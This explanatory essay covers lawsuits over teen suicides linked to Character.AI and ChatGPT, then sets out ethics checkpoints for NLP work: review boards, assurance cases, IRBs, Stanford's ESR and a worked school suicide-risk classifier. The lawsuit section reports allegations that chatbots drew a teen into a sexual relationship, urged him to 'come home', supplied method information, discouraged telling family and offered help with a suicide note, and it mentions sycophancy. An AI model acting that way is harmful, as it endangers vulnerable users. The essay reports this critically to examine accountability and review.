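Two former Google employees launched Character.AI in 2021. The service lets people message chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that a character had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and, in his last conversation, urged him to "come home" to it.

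Character.AI expressed sorrow at Sewell's death but denied responsibility and argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage, so the case could continue. Other families also sued. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. No court therefore decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

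The claim that the company knew of the risks beforehand is also only an allegation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes a court filing in which a group of state attorneys general accuse Character.AI of marketing the service as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". But some risk was foreseeable from public information, because people had been confiding in chatbots since the 1960s, when users of a simple program called ELIZA told it their troubles. After the lawsuits, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health services, and it later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It could have taken either step before offering the characters to teenagers.

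Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, so families with unresolved claims have to wait alongside its other creditors.

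### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. He killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt and offered to help with a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. OpenAI withdrew that model's most sycophantic update the same month he died.

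OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had disguised his intentions to get around ChatGPT's warnings and had broken the company's terms of use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

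The 100 referrals are OpenAI's strongest evidence, but they also help the family. If the software responded to signs of danger that often, OpenAI can hardly say that the conversations didn't reveal the danger, and they still continued. The appeal to the terms of use is weaker, because a rule against discussing suicide is least likely to stop the people it is supposed to protect. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, but it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check which side describes them fairly.

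In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test that stops after a few messages would miss this, but simulated conversations lasting hours could have revealed it before release. The admission doesn't establish what caused any one death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With that many people at risk, some would have died even if ChatGPT had answered every one of them well, but even a small flaw in its answers could do a great deal of harm.

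Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, when OpenAI had been defending the Raine case for eight months. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, without being asked, into philosophical conversations about life as suffering. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the further allegation that ChatGPT helped Mathias schedule social media posts when he said he wanted them to appear after his death. If the transcripts confirm this, it will be hard to argue that he disguised his intentions.

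In February 2026 a San Francisco court began coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33. Some concern deaths, while in others the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the plaintiffs can win by showing that a design defect caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case that stricter standard would not apply.

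Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states filed their own suits on 14 October. The main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. This may be easier to prove than the families' case, because a safety claim can be misleading whether or not ChatGPT caused a particular death. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that its protections for young people were "industry-leading" and that no system could be perfect. In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

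## What an ethics checkpoint is

The new version of Tessa reached people with eating disorders without anyone at NEDA having to approve it first. An ethics checkpoint makes someone responsible for that approval. It is a fixed point in a project where work may not continue until a named person or body has answered predefined questions using predefined evidence.

How much a checkpoint can achieve depends on five things. The first is timing, because a committee can refuse a plan to collect people's messages but can't undo the collection once it has happened. The second is the evidence the reviewers see, which might be the test results themselves or only the project leader's summary. The third is independence, since reviewers may be outsiders or may report to the manager whose project they are reviewing. The fourth is whether they have the power to change or stop the work. The fifth is whether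 somebody checks afterwards that the team did what it promised.

By this definition, the Zurich committee that considered the Reddit experiment wasn't a checkpoint. It met before the experiment began, but it could only advise.

### Codes, checklists, documentation and audits

Documentation, one of several instruments that people often mention alongside checkpoints, comes in different forms. A datasheet records where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is for. A data statement describes whose language the data represents, and a model card gives a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups.

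| Instrument | When it applies | Evidence | Who judges | Can it stop the work? | Does anyone follow up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code of ethics | At all times | None until someone complains | Members themselves, then their society | Rarely; penalties come afterwards | Only after a complaint |
| Ethics statement | When authors write up the work | Whatever the authors mention | The authors | No | No |
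| Checklist | At any stage | The team's own answers | The team | Only if someone acts on the answers | Seldom |
| Documentation | Usually on release | A description of the data or model | Its makers | No | Only if they update it |
| Audit | Usually after development | Records, data and tests | Internal or outside auditors | Depends on who ordered it | Sometimes |
| Monitoring | After release | Logs, error rates and complaints | Usually the operator | Only if someone may switch the system off | Continuously |
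| Checkpoint | Before the next stage | Evidence set in advance | A named person or body, ideally outside the team | Yes | It should |

An instrument can move from one row to another if someone gains the power to act on it. On its *Researchers* page, ACL asks authors to use its responsible research checklist from the start of a project. Authors fill it in themselves and may answer "No" if they give a justification. The checklist becomes part of a checkpoint only when a reviewer reads the answers and can hold up the paper. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, uses a checklist only to help people spot issues, and warns that they may otherwise think completing it guarantees compliance.

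A school may buy a classifier even if its model card accurately reports that it works badly for one dialect. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, consider such documents useful but "nowhere near enough", and complain that audits tend to come too late. That criticism applies to audits of finished systems. An audit is a checkpoint if it takes place during development and the company needs the auditor's approval before release.

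### A review board with a veto

The most direct proposal for NLP came from the first ACL ethics workshop in Valencia. In *Ethical by Design*, Leidner and Plachouras (2017) took the idea from privacy engineering that designers should build protection in from the beginning and applied it to ethics in general. They worked at Thomson Reuters and intended their proposal for companies as well as research institutes. Their proposed ethics review board would follow an idea from experiment to business case to product.

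A scientist or product manager first writes a document outlining the idea. The board works out whom it would affect, directly and indirectly, and which values are at stake, then approves or vetoes it. If the project goes ahead, the team submits its detailed specifications and plan to the board, which examines the methods and can ask for more information. The board reviews the project again when the research or development is finished, and at regular intervals once the product is in use. It keeps a permanent record of anything it considers unethical.

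The staff responsible for ethics would report through a vice president for governance, not through the managers of each phase, to protect the review from pressure. The board might include lawyers, philosophers and human rights experts, some of them independent of the company. It might also include workers' representatives if the project could automate jobs. A small company could hire an outside board.

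Leidner and Plachouras call the veto the ideal but accept that organisations might arrange things differently. This is a large concession, because a board without a veto can only advise, like Zurich's committee.

Leidner and Plachouras tried the proposal on two cases in a thought experiment. In the first, bots flooded the Twitter hashtag #YaMeCance, which Mexican activists used to campaign against violence and corruption, and made conversation there impossible. A board should reject such a project at the planning stage, though people who run propaganda bots are unlikely to set one up. In the second, a 1978 version of the Unix spelling checker emailed words it didn't recognise to its programmer, who used them to improve the dictionary. They admit that a board might miss this, since a keen programmer could forget to mention the feature or not see why it mattered.

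They propose that the board stay in informal contact with developers and have someone review the code when it has suspicions. A board member who hears that a team plans to use crowdworkers can bring up the minimum wage before anyone posts a task. This would probably catch more problems than a formal meeting but make the board less independent, because it is harder to veto the work of people you chat with every week.

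### Questions for each stage

A board also has to know what to ask. In *The Only Way is Ethics*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) condense their whitepaper into a list of dos and don'ts for each stage of research on large language models. They searched the ACL Anthology and the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for relevant papers, then added and removed items using their own judgment.

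Proponents of ethics checkpoints want researchers to ask, before a project starts, why anyone should automate the task, and to involve the people it would affect early enough for them to object. Researchers should not collect data from websites whose owners have asked automated collectors to stay away. They should treat crowdworkers as research participants, with informed consent and, where possible, formal ethics approval. After training a model, researchers should test the version people will use, because compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can make its harms worse. They should then release it in stages, starting with trusted researchers, and keep monitoring it.

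A team could ignore most of this advice, but it becomes more useful when a board uses it. For example, a board can ask "Did you test the compressed model?", which has a definite answer, and refuse to approve a release until the answer is yes. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that their resources largely reflect a Western moral perspective and that some apply only to English.

### Making the team argue its case

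A team can answer every question and still draw the wrong conclusion from its evidence. Burr and Leslie's method, ethical assurance, has the team write out its reasoning. It adapts the safety case, a written argument that a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, is safe enough to operate under stated conditions. In an ethical assurance case, the team argues that its system meets an ethical goal such as fairness.

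The running example is software that ranks hospital patients by how likely they are to get worse. The team first has to state its goal precisely. "The software is fair" is too vague because fairness has many meanings. A better goal is that healthcare professionals' use of the software in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity, provided the team also defines health equity.

Next, the team makes claims about the project or the software that would together support the goal, such as that the training data properly represents patients with poor access to healthcare. The team then attaches evidence to each claim that needs it. The last element is the warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the assumption that connects evidence to a claim. For example, using equal error rates for rich and poor patients as evidence that the software is fair assumes that the hospital's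 records are equally reliable for both groups. If poor patients often go undiagnosed, some of the software's mistakes will match the records and appear correct.

Writing down the warrant is probably the most useful step, because a weak argument often depends on an unstated assumption. In one of Burr and Leslie's examples, an imaginary team claims to have consulted experts to ensure that bias "has been minimised". Burr and Leslie add that this claim needs evidence, but the minutes of the meeting would prove only that the experts met.

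The team outlines the argument at the start and fills it in as the project proceeds, which makes it harder to invent a justification at the end. Burr and Leslie expect the objection that companies will use assurance cases to make bad projects look respectable. They reply that a published argument lets outsiders find the gaps, but this works only if the company publishes it and outsiders have the time and expertise to read it. They answer the objection that the process is too much work for small organisations by saying that low-risk projects need only a brief version. Ethical assurance can't stop a project by itself, but it gives a board a better basis for judgment than a list of good intentions.

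### An example: flagging suicide risk in students' messages

A company might want to sell schools a classifier that reads what students write on their school accounts and alerts someone when a message suggests a risk of suicide. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies that already monitor students online, twelve of them around the clock. Ten said they used AI to flag students' activity, but only six said they had a team of people to check the flags. Leidner and Plachouras had raised a similar concern about software that judges how serious a suicide note is. They asked whether the chance of directing help to the right people justifies analysing someone's private goodbyes without consent.

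The checkpoints below draw partly on *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that ethics committees review AI research in three stages. One of its examples is a suicide-risk model for high schools.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who decides | What would stop the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining the problem | Should schools read these messages, and what may happen after a flag? | Written limits on use; the views of students, parents and counsellors | A review board that includes students and counsellors | Schools have too few counsellors to respond, or can't keep to the limits |
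| Collecting messages | May the company train on these messages? | Consent forms; a plan for storage and deletion | A research ethics committee | Students don't know or can't refuse, or the storage isn't secure |
| Labelling | Can annotators recognise risk, and can they bear the work? | A trial round of labels; terms on pay, daily limits and counselling | The committee, with an outside clinician | Clinicians disagree too often, or annotators have no support |
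| Training | Can a counsellor see why the software flagged a message? | Design documents; sample explanations | Counsellors and an outside engineer | The explanations make no sense to counsellors |
| Testing | How many students does it miss, and how many does it flag wrongly? | Both error rates for each group of students, on the exact version for sale | The review board, with an outside statistician | Results fall outside limits that the board set before the test |
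| Release | Does it help students in one school? | A small trial, with a record of what followed each flag | The committee and the school board | A flag leads to punishment, or counsellors can't keep up |
| Use | Does it still work as the board approved it? | Logs, complaints, missed cases and a list of changes | A named official who can switch it off | Errors pass a preset limit, or the company changes the model without approval |

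The limits on use probably matter most. In Eto and colleagues' example, a high risk score leads only to discreet contact from a counsellor, who can overrule the software. The school may not enter the score in a student's official record, use it for discipline or report it to outsiders.

These limits may be hard to keep. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose offensive joke in an online chat set off the monitoring software Gaggle. According to her mother, officers arrested her the same morning, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software as intended. But Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, so a school there can't promise that a flagged message will stay with the counsellor. A board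 should learn this before anyone builds the software.

Collecting the messages is difficult because students can't easily refuse something their school asks for. The company could instead ask former students to donate old messages. This would take longer, but they would be freer to refuse. Secure storage also matters. Fortune (2025) reported that school officials had accidentally given reporters links to Gaggle's screenshots of flagged writing, which opened without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but keeps the links open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly.

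Testing a classifier requires calculating how many of the people it flags are really at risk. In *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, a review of earlier studies, models predicting self-injury without suicidal intent identified 51% of the adolescents who injured themselves and correctly cleared 96% of those who didn't. If a classifier were equally accurate for suicide risk, and 100 of a district's 10,000 students were at serious risk, it would find 51 of them and miss 49. It would also flag 4% of the other 9,900 students, or 396 people, so only about one flagged student in nine would really be at risk.

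This result isn't unusually bad. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, which combined 53 studies, reports that 6% to 17% of flags were correct. These models predicted what people would do later, which is harder than noticing that a student has written about suicide, so a message classifier might do better.

Whether one in nine is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. If a counsellor has a quiet word with 447 students and 51 of them get help, many parents would accept that. In Polk County, Florida, where the software can also lead to involuntary psychiatric examinations, Lurye reports 72 such cases from nearly 500 alerts over four years. With consequences like that, the same error rate looks much worse. A board can't judge the test results without knowing the limits on use, and it should set the acceptable error rates with those limits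 in mind. (Some proposals, such as *The Moral Check* (2026), would have numerical scores decide whether a system may proceed.)

The board should also ask for error rates by group, since the American Academy of Pediatrics warns that biased software may misjudge risk in some groups of students. Schools rarely have these figures. In Lawrence, Kansas, the software produced more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, and homework had set off over 200 of them. The public knows this only because the Associated Press requested the records. Officials there also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which is a serious argument for using it, but a list of alerts can't show how many students the software missed.

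Eto and colleagues would add a step between testing on old data and a real trial. Counsellors would rate the software's output for past or invented students, without acting on it. This would show whether the counsellors understand the alerts before a mistake can affect anyone. Once real use begins, the committee would require a shutdown plan and a monitoring plan that names who reviews the results and what would trigger a suspension.

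The trial could also compare different responses to a flag. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes an existing service in which the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot suggests a hotline, helps with a safety plan and notifies school staff. If she denies it, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. Asking first spares many students the embarrassment of being called in. But a suicidal student may well deny the problem, and the clinician's review could then come too late.

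At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted Eto and colleagues' framework, and reviewers say it makes them more confident. But this evidence doesn't show that participants are any safer. Eto and colleagues criticise an earlier pilot of AI questions for ethics committees for the same reason, since it reported reviewers' attitudes without showing an improvement in participants' safety.

### One checkpoint or several?

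A single review just before release would come too late for some faults, though it would be simpler. If the board discovers at that point that students never agreed to the use of their messages, it can order the company to delete the data and the classifier, but the annotators will already have read the messages. Other faults spread from stage to stage, as Catapang argues, which makes late repairs less effective than early ones. If annotators mislabel slang as a sign of danger, the classifier learns the mistake, and a test that uses the same labels will count it as correct. Leidner and Plachouras add that an early veto wastes less money. An early veto is also easier to give, because a board will be reluctant to reject a product after a company has spent two years on it.

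A single review at the start has the opposite weakness, because nobody yet knows the error rates or what schools will do with the alerts. Burr and Leslie connect this with Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Several checkpoints let a board make each decision when it has some evidence and can still act on it, though they don't remove the dilemma.

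Adding checkpoints reduces false passes, where a serious fault gets through, but increases false blocks, where an acceptable project is stopped. Suppose three checkpoints work independently, and each catches half of all serious faults and wrongly stops 5% of acceptable projects. Together they will miss one serious fault in eight and stop about 14% of acceptable projects. In practice more faults will get through, because judges with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things.

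Dividing a project into stages can also encourage what Leidner and Plachouras call compartmentalisation, behaving well in one area while ignoring the whole. The committee approves the consent forms, the statistician approves the error rates, and nobody notices that the school's only counsellor works two days a week. One board following the project throughout would help, and so would an assurance case, because every claim in it has to support the same overall goal. But a board that has approved a project four times may find it hard to admit at the fifth review that the idea was bad.

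Delay is another drawback of review. Leidner and Plachouras answer that review protects a company's reputation and reduces its risks. That gives the company a reason to accept delay, but it doesn't help a student whom the software might have helped in the meantime. How much the delay matters to that student depends on whether the software works, and O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on this. When the benefit is so uncertain, a few months' delay to run a proper trial seems reasonable. Under Burr and Leslie's principle of proportionality, a spelling checker would not need such a trial.

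People may also treat ethics as finished once a project has passed a stage, even if the project later changes, as the Reddit experiment and Tessa both did. Good records help. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a research platform that records who gave each approval, why, and exactly which version of the work it covered. Eto and colleagues propose that any material change to a model's behaviour, training data or purpose be reviewed to decide whether it needs new approval. Someone still has to decide which changes are material, and a company that updates its model every week has a reason to classify few of them that way.

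## Review before a project starts

If an NLP project goes through any checkpoint, the first is likely to be a research ethics committee. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) and has at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Researchers send it a protocol describing whom they will recruit, what those people will do and how the team will store the data. They have to wait for approval before collecting data, and return to the committee before changing the design. The committee can approve the protocol, require changes or refuse it, and no official of the institution can overrule a refusal. Zurich's committee, by contrast, could not require changes to the Reddit experiment or stop it from going ahead.

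According to the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, the committee must check that a study's design is sound and exposes nobody to unnecessary risk. It then weighs the remaining risks against any benefit to the participants and the importance of what researchers may learn.

### What counts as research on people

A project needs this review only if it meets two definitions in the Common Rule, which Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, apply to NLP. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher does one of two things:

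- gets information by interacting with her or intervening in her life, and then uses or analyses it
- obtains, uses or generates private information that identifies her.

Research using public text usually falls outside the Common Rule, which covers research that involves interacting with people or using their identifiable private information. A researcher who downloads a million forum posts doesn't interact with anyone. The posts aren't private either, because the rule defines private information as information that people could reasonably expect nobody to record or make public. A widow who described her husband's last weeks to other bereaved people might consider her post private, but anyone could read it.

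Annotators are harder to classify. Suppose a student pays crowdworkers to mark which of those posts sound suicidal. She interacts with the workers and uses what they send her, but the labels are about the posts, so many universities would regard the workers as temporary research staff. If she also asks their ages to study whether older workers see more danger, the data is about the workers and they become human subjects, though they read the same distressing posts in both cases. Kaushik and colleagues report that some institutions treat all such crowdworkers as human subjects, while others treat hardly any that way.

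This distinction creates a loophole. One team could collect the labels and the workers' ages, then publish the anonymised data without analysing the ages. A second team could download the dataset and analyse the ages. Under some universities' policies, neither team would need review, but a single team doing both would, even though the workers are affected in the same way. NLP researchers could do this unintentionally, because they often collect data first and think of questions later.

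Much of the NLP research that involves human subjects is exempt from full review. Harmless experiments on adults are exempt if the participants agree beforehand, and if either the records don't identify them or a leak couldn't reasonably get them into legal trouble or damage their finances, career, education or reputation. But researchers can't declare their own studies exempt, as Kaushik and colleagues stress. They have to describe the study to the committee, which usually reviews this description faster than a full protocol. At an institution bound by the Common Rule, a researcher who skips this step breaks the rules even if the committee would have found the study exempt.

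Under the rules, a committee also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn, such as effects on public policy. Without this sensible limit, a committee could block a study of immigration because its members disliked the policies that might follow. But the limit also means an American committee reviewing the prison-term model of Chen and colleagues would have had to ignore whether courts would use it.

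SACHRP, which advises the US health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that committees also reduce risks to living people who aren't research subjects but whom the research may affect. This modest extension could cover the friends who appear in a volunteer's donated messages, but it would not obviously cover everyone who might one day face a judge who uses a sentencing tool.

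### How often NLP researchers go to a committee

For *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021), Santy, Rani and Choudhury searched papers from the main NLP conferences, journals and workshops for terms such as "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form". They found 210 papers up to 2019 and checked them by hand. Researchers had sought ethics approval for fewer than 0.8% of all papers published since 2006. The share was rising but was still below 1.3% for papers since 2016. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, about 35% of papers mentioned ethics review.

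The NLP figures may slightly overstate how many projects were reviewed, because 29 of the 210 papers mentioned a consent form but not a committee. Other researchers may have had approval and not said so. Santy and colleagues think this is rare, but they base that on their own experience and conversations with colleagues.

The low percentage is less damning than it looks. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) points out that many NLP papers involve no participants, so no committee would expect to see them. It is fairer to count only papers that used crowdworkers. Kaushik and colleagues cite such a count by Boaz Shmueli and others, covering 703 papers from three ACL conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 (2%) mentioned review or an exemption. Many of the rest probably used workers only as labellers, but it is hard to believe that nearly all did.

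Santy and colleagues also recorded what researchers had sought approval for. Excluding workshops, researchers had sought approval for 58 papers, some for more than one reason. The reasons were collecting data in 24 papers, annotation in 20, user studies in 12 and scraping in seven. One paper involved approval for reusing an existing dataset and one for a whole system, so even researchers who went to a committee rarely asked it about the system they were building.

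The closest later count comes from outside NLP. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to find papers at two large AI conferences that collected new data from people. Of those papers, 25.8% reported independent ethics review. The rate was 53.6% at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, but 9.9% at AAAI from 2021 to 2023. In 2021, NeurIPS began using a checklist to ask authors about approval, which may explain part of the gap. If so, some AAAI authors may have had approval but not reported it because nobody asked.

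In 2025, EMNLP published the checklists of its accepted papers, which include a question about whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of these checklists. Authors answered yes far less often to the questions about annotators and human subjects, including the one on approval, than to most others. This doesn't show that they avoided ethics boards, because authors who used no annotators have no reason to answer yes. In 77 of the 1,809 main-conference checklists, authors contradicted themselves by saying they had used no annotators or human subjects and then answering yes to a question about them.

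### Why committees are not enough

Rogers and colleagues encourage researchers to use their own institution's committee, but they give four reasons why the ACL should also set a minimum standard:

- Researchers disagree about when a project needs review, and few NLP papers have had one.
- Laws and institutional practices differ between countries. If an institution ignored privacy or human rights, the ACL would need a standard of its own to refuse the resulting paper.
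- Some committees lack the expertise to judge whether a project is legal, and their remits vary, so readers can't tell what an approval covers.
- Authors and reviewers will sometimes follow different rules. Authors should be free to defend the rules they work under at home, but not to go below a minimum that the field shares.

The uncertainty over what an approval covers is a practical problem. After a meeting at NAACL 2021, several researchers argued that the ACL's ethics review was unnecessary because American committees already covered everything in it. They evidently didn't know about the rule on long-range effects.

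People who work with committees also doubt their expertise. In *Looking before we leap*, Kherroubi Garcia (2023) summarises a report he co-wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The report drew on workshops, interviews and existing literature, and found that many committees lacked the training and resources to assess AI research. Their principles came from medicine, where researchers usually meet their subjects, and their members were often unpaid.

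A minimum standard enforced by the ACL would still come too late to protect anyone during the research, because authors submit papers after the work is done, but funders can step in earlier.

### Review as a condition of funding

In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which deals with the risks to society that a research ethics committee leaves out (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). The group persuaded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research at the university, not to release grant money until the researchers had completed the review.

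Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. It must describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give principles for dealing with those risks and explain how their design follows those principles. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

HAI judges the proposals on their merits and passes those it wants to fund to the ESR. At least two professors read each proposal, including one from a different field. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the applicants don't see. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which applicants have to reply. The exchange continues, in writing or in a meeting, until the panel is satisfied or gives up. The panel then makes a recommendation to HAI, which makes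 the final decision.

One large project proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked how the system would support teachers rather than replace them, whose data would train it, and whether it would learn to neglect pupils who were likely to drop out. The last question arose because the researchers planned to reward the system for keeping pupils engaged over a long period, and it could earn more reward by concentrating on those who would probably have stayed anyway. The researchers promised to design the system for a classroom with a teacher present, test it on different groups and work with experts on educational equity.

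The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team developing a noninvasive way to measure people's stress at work. The danger was that employers or governments would use the technology for surveillance. After two rounds of discussion, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published about it, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore those explanations.

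In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It sent back all six of the large proposals and ten of the smaller ones for a reply, three of those ten more than once. It eventually recommended all 41. Its comments were often useful even to teams that didn't have to reply. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, reviewers raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

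Leaders of 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. With so few answers that figure is very uncertain, and Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Interviews with 16 researchers were more informative:

- Four could name something concrete they had changed. One had considered making privacy the main subject of the research.
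- Six said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to affect their work.
- Five reported no change.
- One might have changed the data collection, but had already finished it.

Bernstein and colleagues admit that they had no measure of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the review. In the interviews, a medical researcher complained of wanting help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks and not getting it, and an engineer called the second round of questions "a little bit like busy work". The panel consisted entirely of Stanford faculty, with nobody from the communities that the projects might affect.

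By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. The most common risks were bias (in 80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and making existing inequalities worse (60%). The letter doesn't give the number of projects that changed or failed to win the panel's support. It describes one team that was building software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons, and promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor what people did with it. The panel thought this was too little. The team then consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more advice, which led the ESR to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

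The evidence shows that the ESR makes researchers think about risks they had missed, and that some change their plans. Nobody has compared projects that went through it with similar ones that didn't.

Funders can run ethics reviews on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's research programme reviewed every proposal it was considering for funding. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, independent experts screened most of the proposals, and serious cases received a fuller assessment.

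Researchers who don't like a funder's conditions can look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues give this answer to the worry that the ESR threatens academic freedom, and it is a fair one. But a team determined to avoid the review can do the same, especially if a company is willing to fund the work.

### Ethics sheets

Many projects attempt the same task, so a panel that reviews them one at a time has to raise the same issues repeatedly. Saif Mohammad, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada, proposed a way to avoid this in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2022). An ethics sheet is an article, like a survey of past research, that sets out the assumptions and ethical issues in a whole task before anyone builds a dataset or system for it. Mohammad's example, on emotion recognition, lists 50 considerations covering task definition, data, method, evaluation, and the effects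 on privacy and on particular groups.

A sheet can help most in defining the task. Suppose a company wants software that reads employees' emails and reports who is unhappy. Annotators can only label how an email seems to them, not what its writer felt, so a model trained on their labels predicts how readers would perceive the writer. A manager who sees "unhappy: 85%" will take it as a fact about the employee. More data would not fix this, and a research ethics committee that checks the annotators' consent forms has no particular reason to notice it. Someone who had read the sheet might decide to report only the average mood of a large department, or to drop the software and ask employees how they feel.

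A sheet can serve hundreds of teams, including those at companies with no committee. But nobody has to read it, and a team given a list of 50 considerations has to work out which matter most for its project. A sheet would be more effective if a panel like the ESR's made applicants explain how they had dealt with the relevant considerations. Sheets also go out of date. One written for programs that label sentences as happy or sad would need additions for a chatbot that responds to a user's mood over several months.

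### Is early review best?

Bernstein and colleagues argue that researchers should consider ethics at the start, before they have settled on their data, models and methods of evaluation. Before collecting data, a researcher can drop a question about workers' health or raise their pay by editing the plan. Afterwards, fixing the same problems may mean discarding a dataset that took a year to build, and some wrongs, such as deceiving people, can't be undone.

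On the other hand, a plan contains little information about how people will use the result. Stanford HAI finds it more productive to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it than on its own. A hospital, a school and an insurance company might all use the same text classifier, and the reviewers of a grant proposal often can't know which will. Even the researchers may not know what they will do with their data. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it affects NLP badly because so many people reuse its models and datasets.

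Serious faults are quicker to repair at the planning stage but harder to notice. To use invented figures, suppose that a serious fault takes one week to repair in a plan and 20 weeks in a finished system, and that reviewers notice 30% of such faults in a plan and 90% in a finished system.

| When reviewers look | Average repair time per fault | Faults that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only at the plan | 0.3 weeks | 70% |
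| Only at the finished system | 18 weeks | 10% |
| At both | 12.9 weeks | 7% |

Early review alone takes little time, mainly because early repairs are quick, but it catches less than a third of the faults. Adding it to a late review is still worthwhile because each early repair takes 19 weeks less than a late one. The table is based on the assumption that a late repair is always possible. That isn't true for consent and deception, so a committee should settle those questions before the work begins, even if it knows little about the eventual use.

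In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019), Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argue that approval beforehand has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that committees should also examine studies afterwards. Kherroubi Garcia suggests that committees review risky AI projects at least twice, for example when the team collects data and again before it publishes. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for an update on ethical issues in each project's annual report to its funder.

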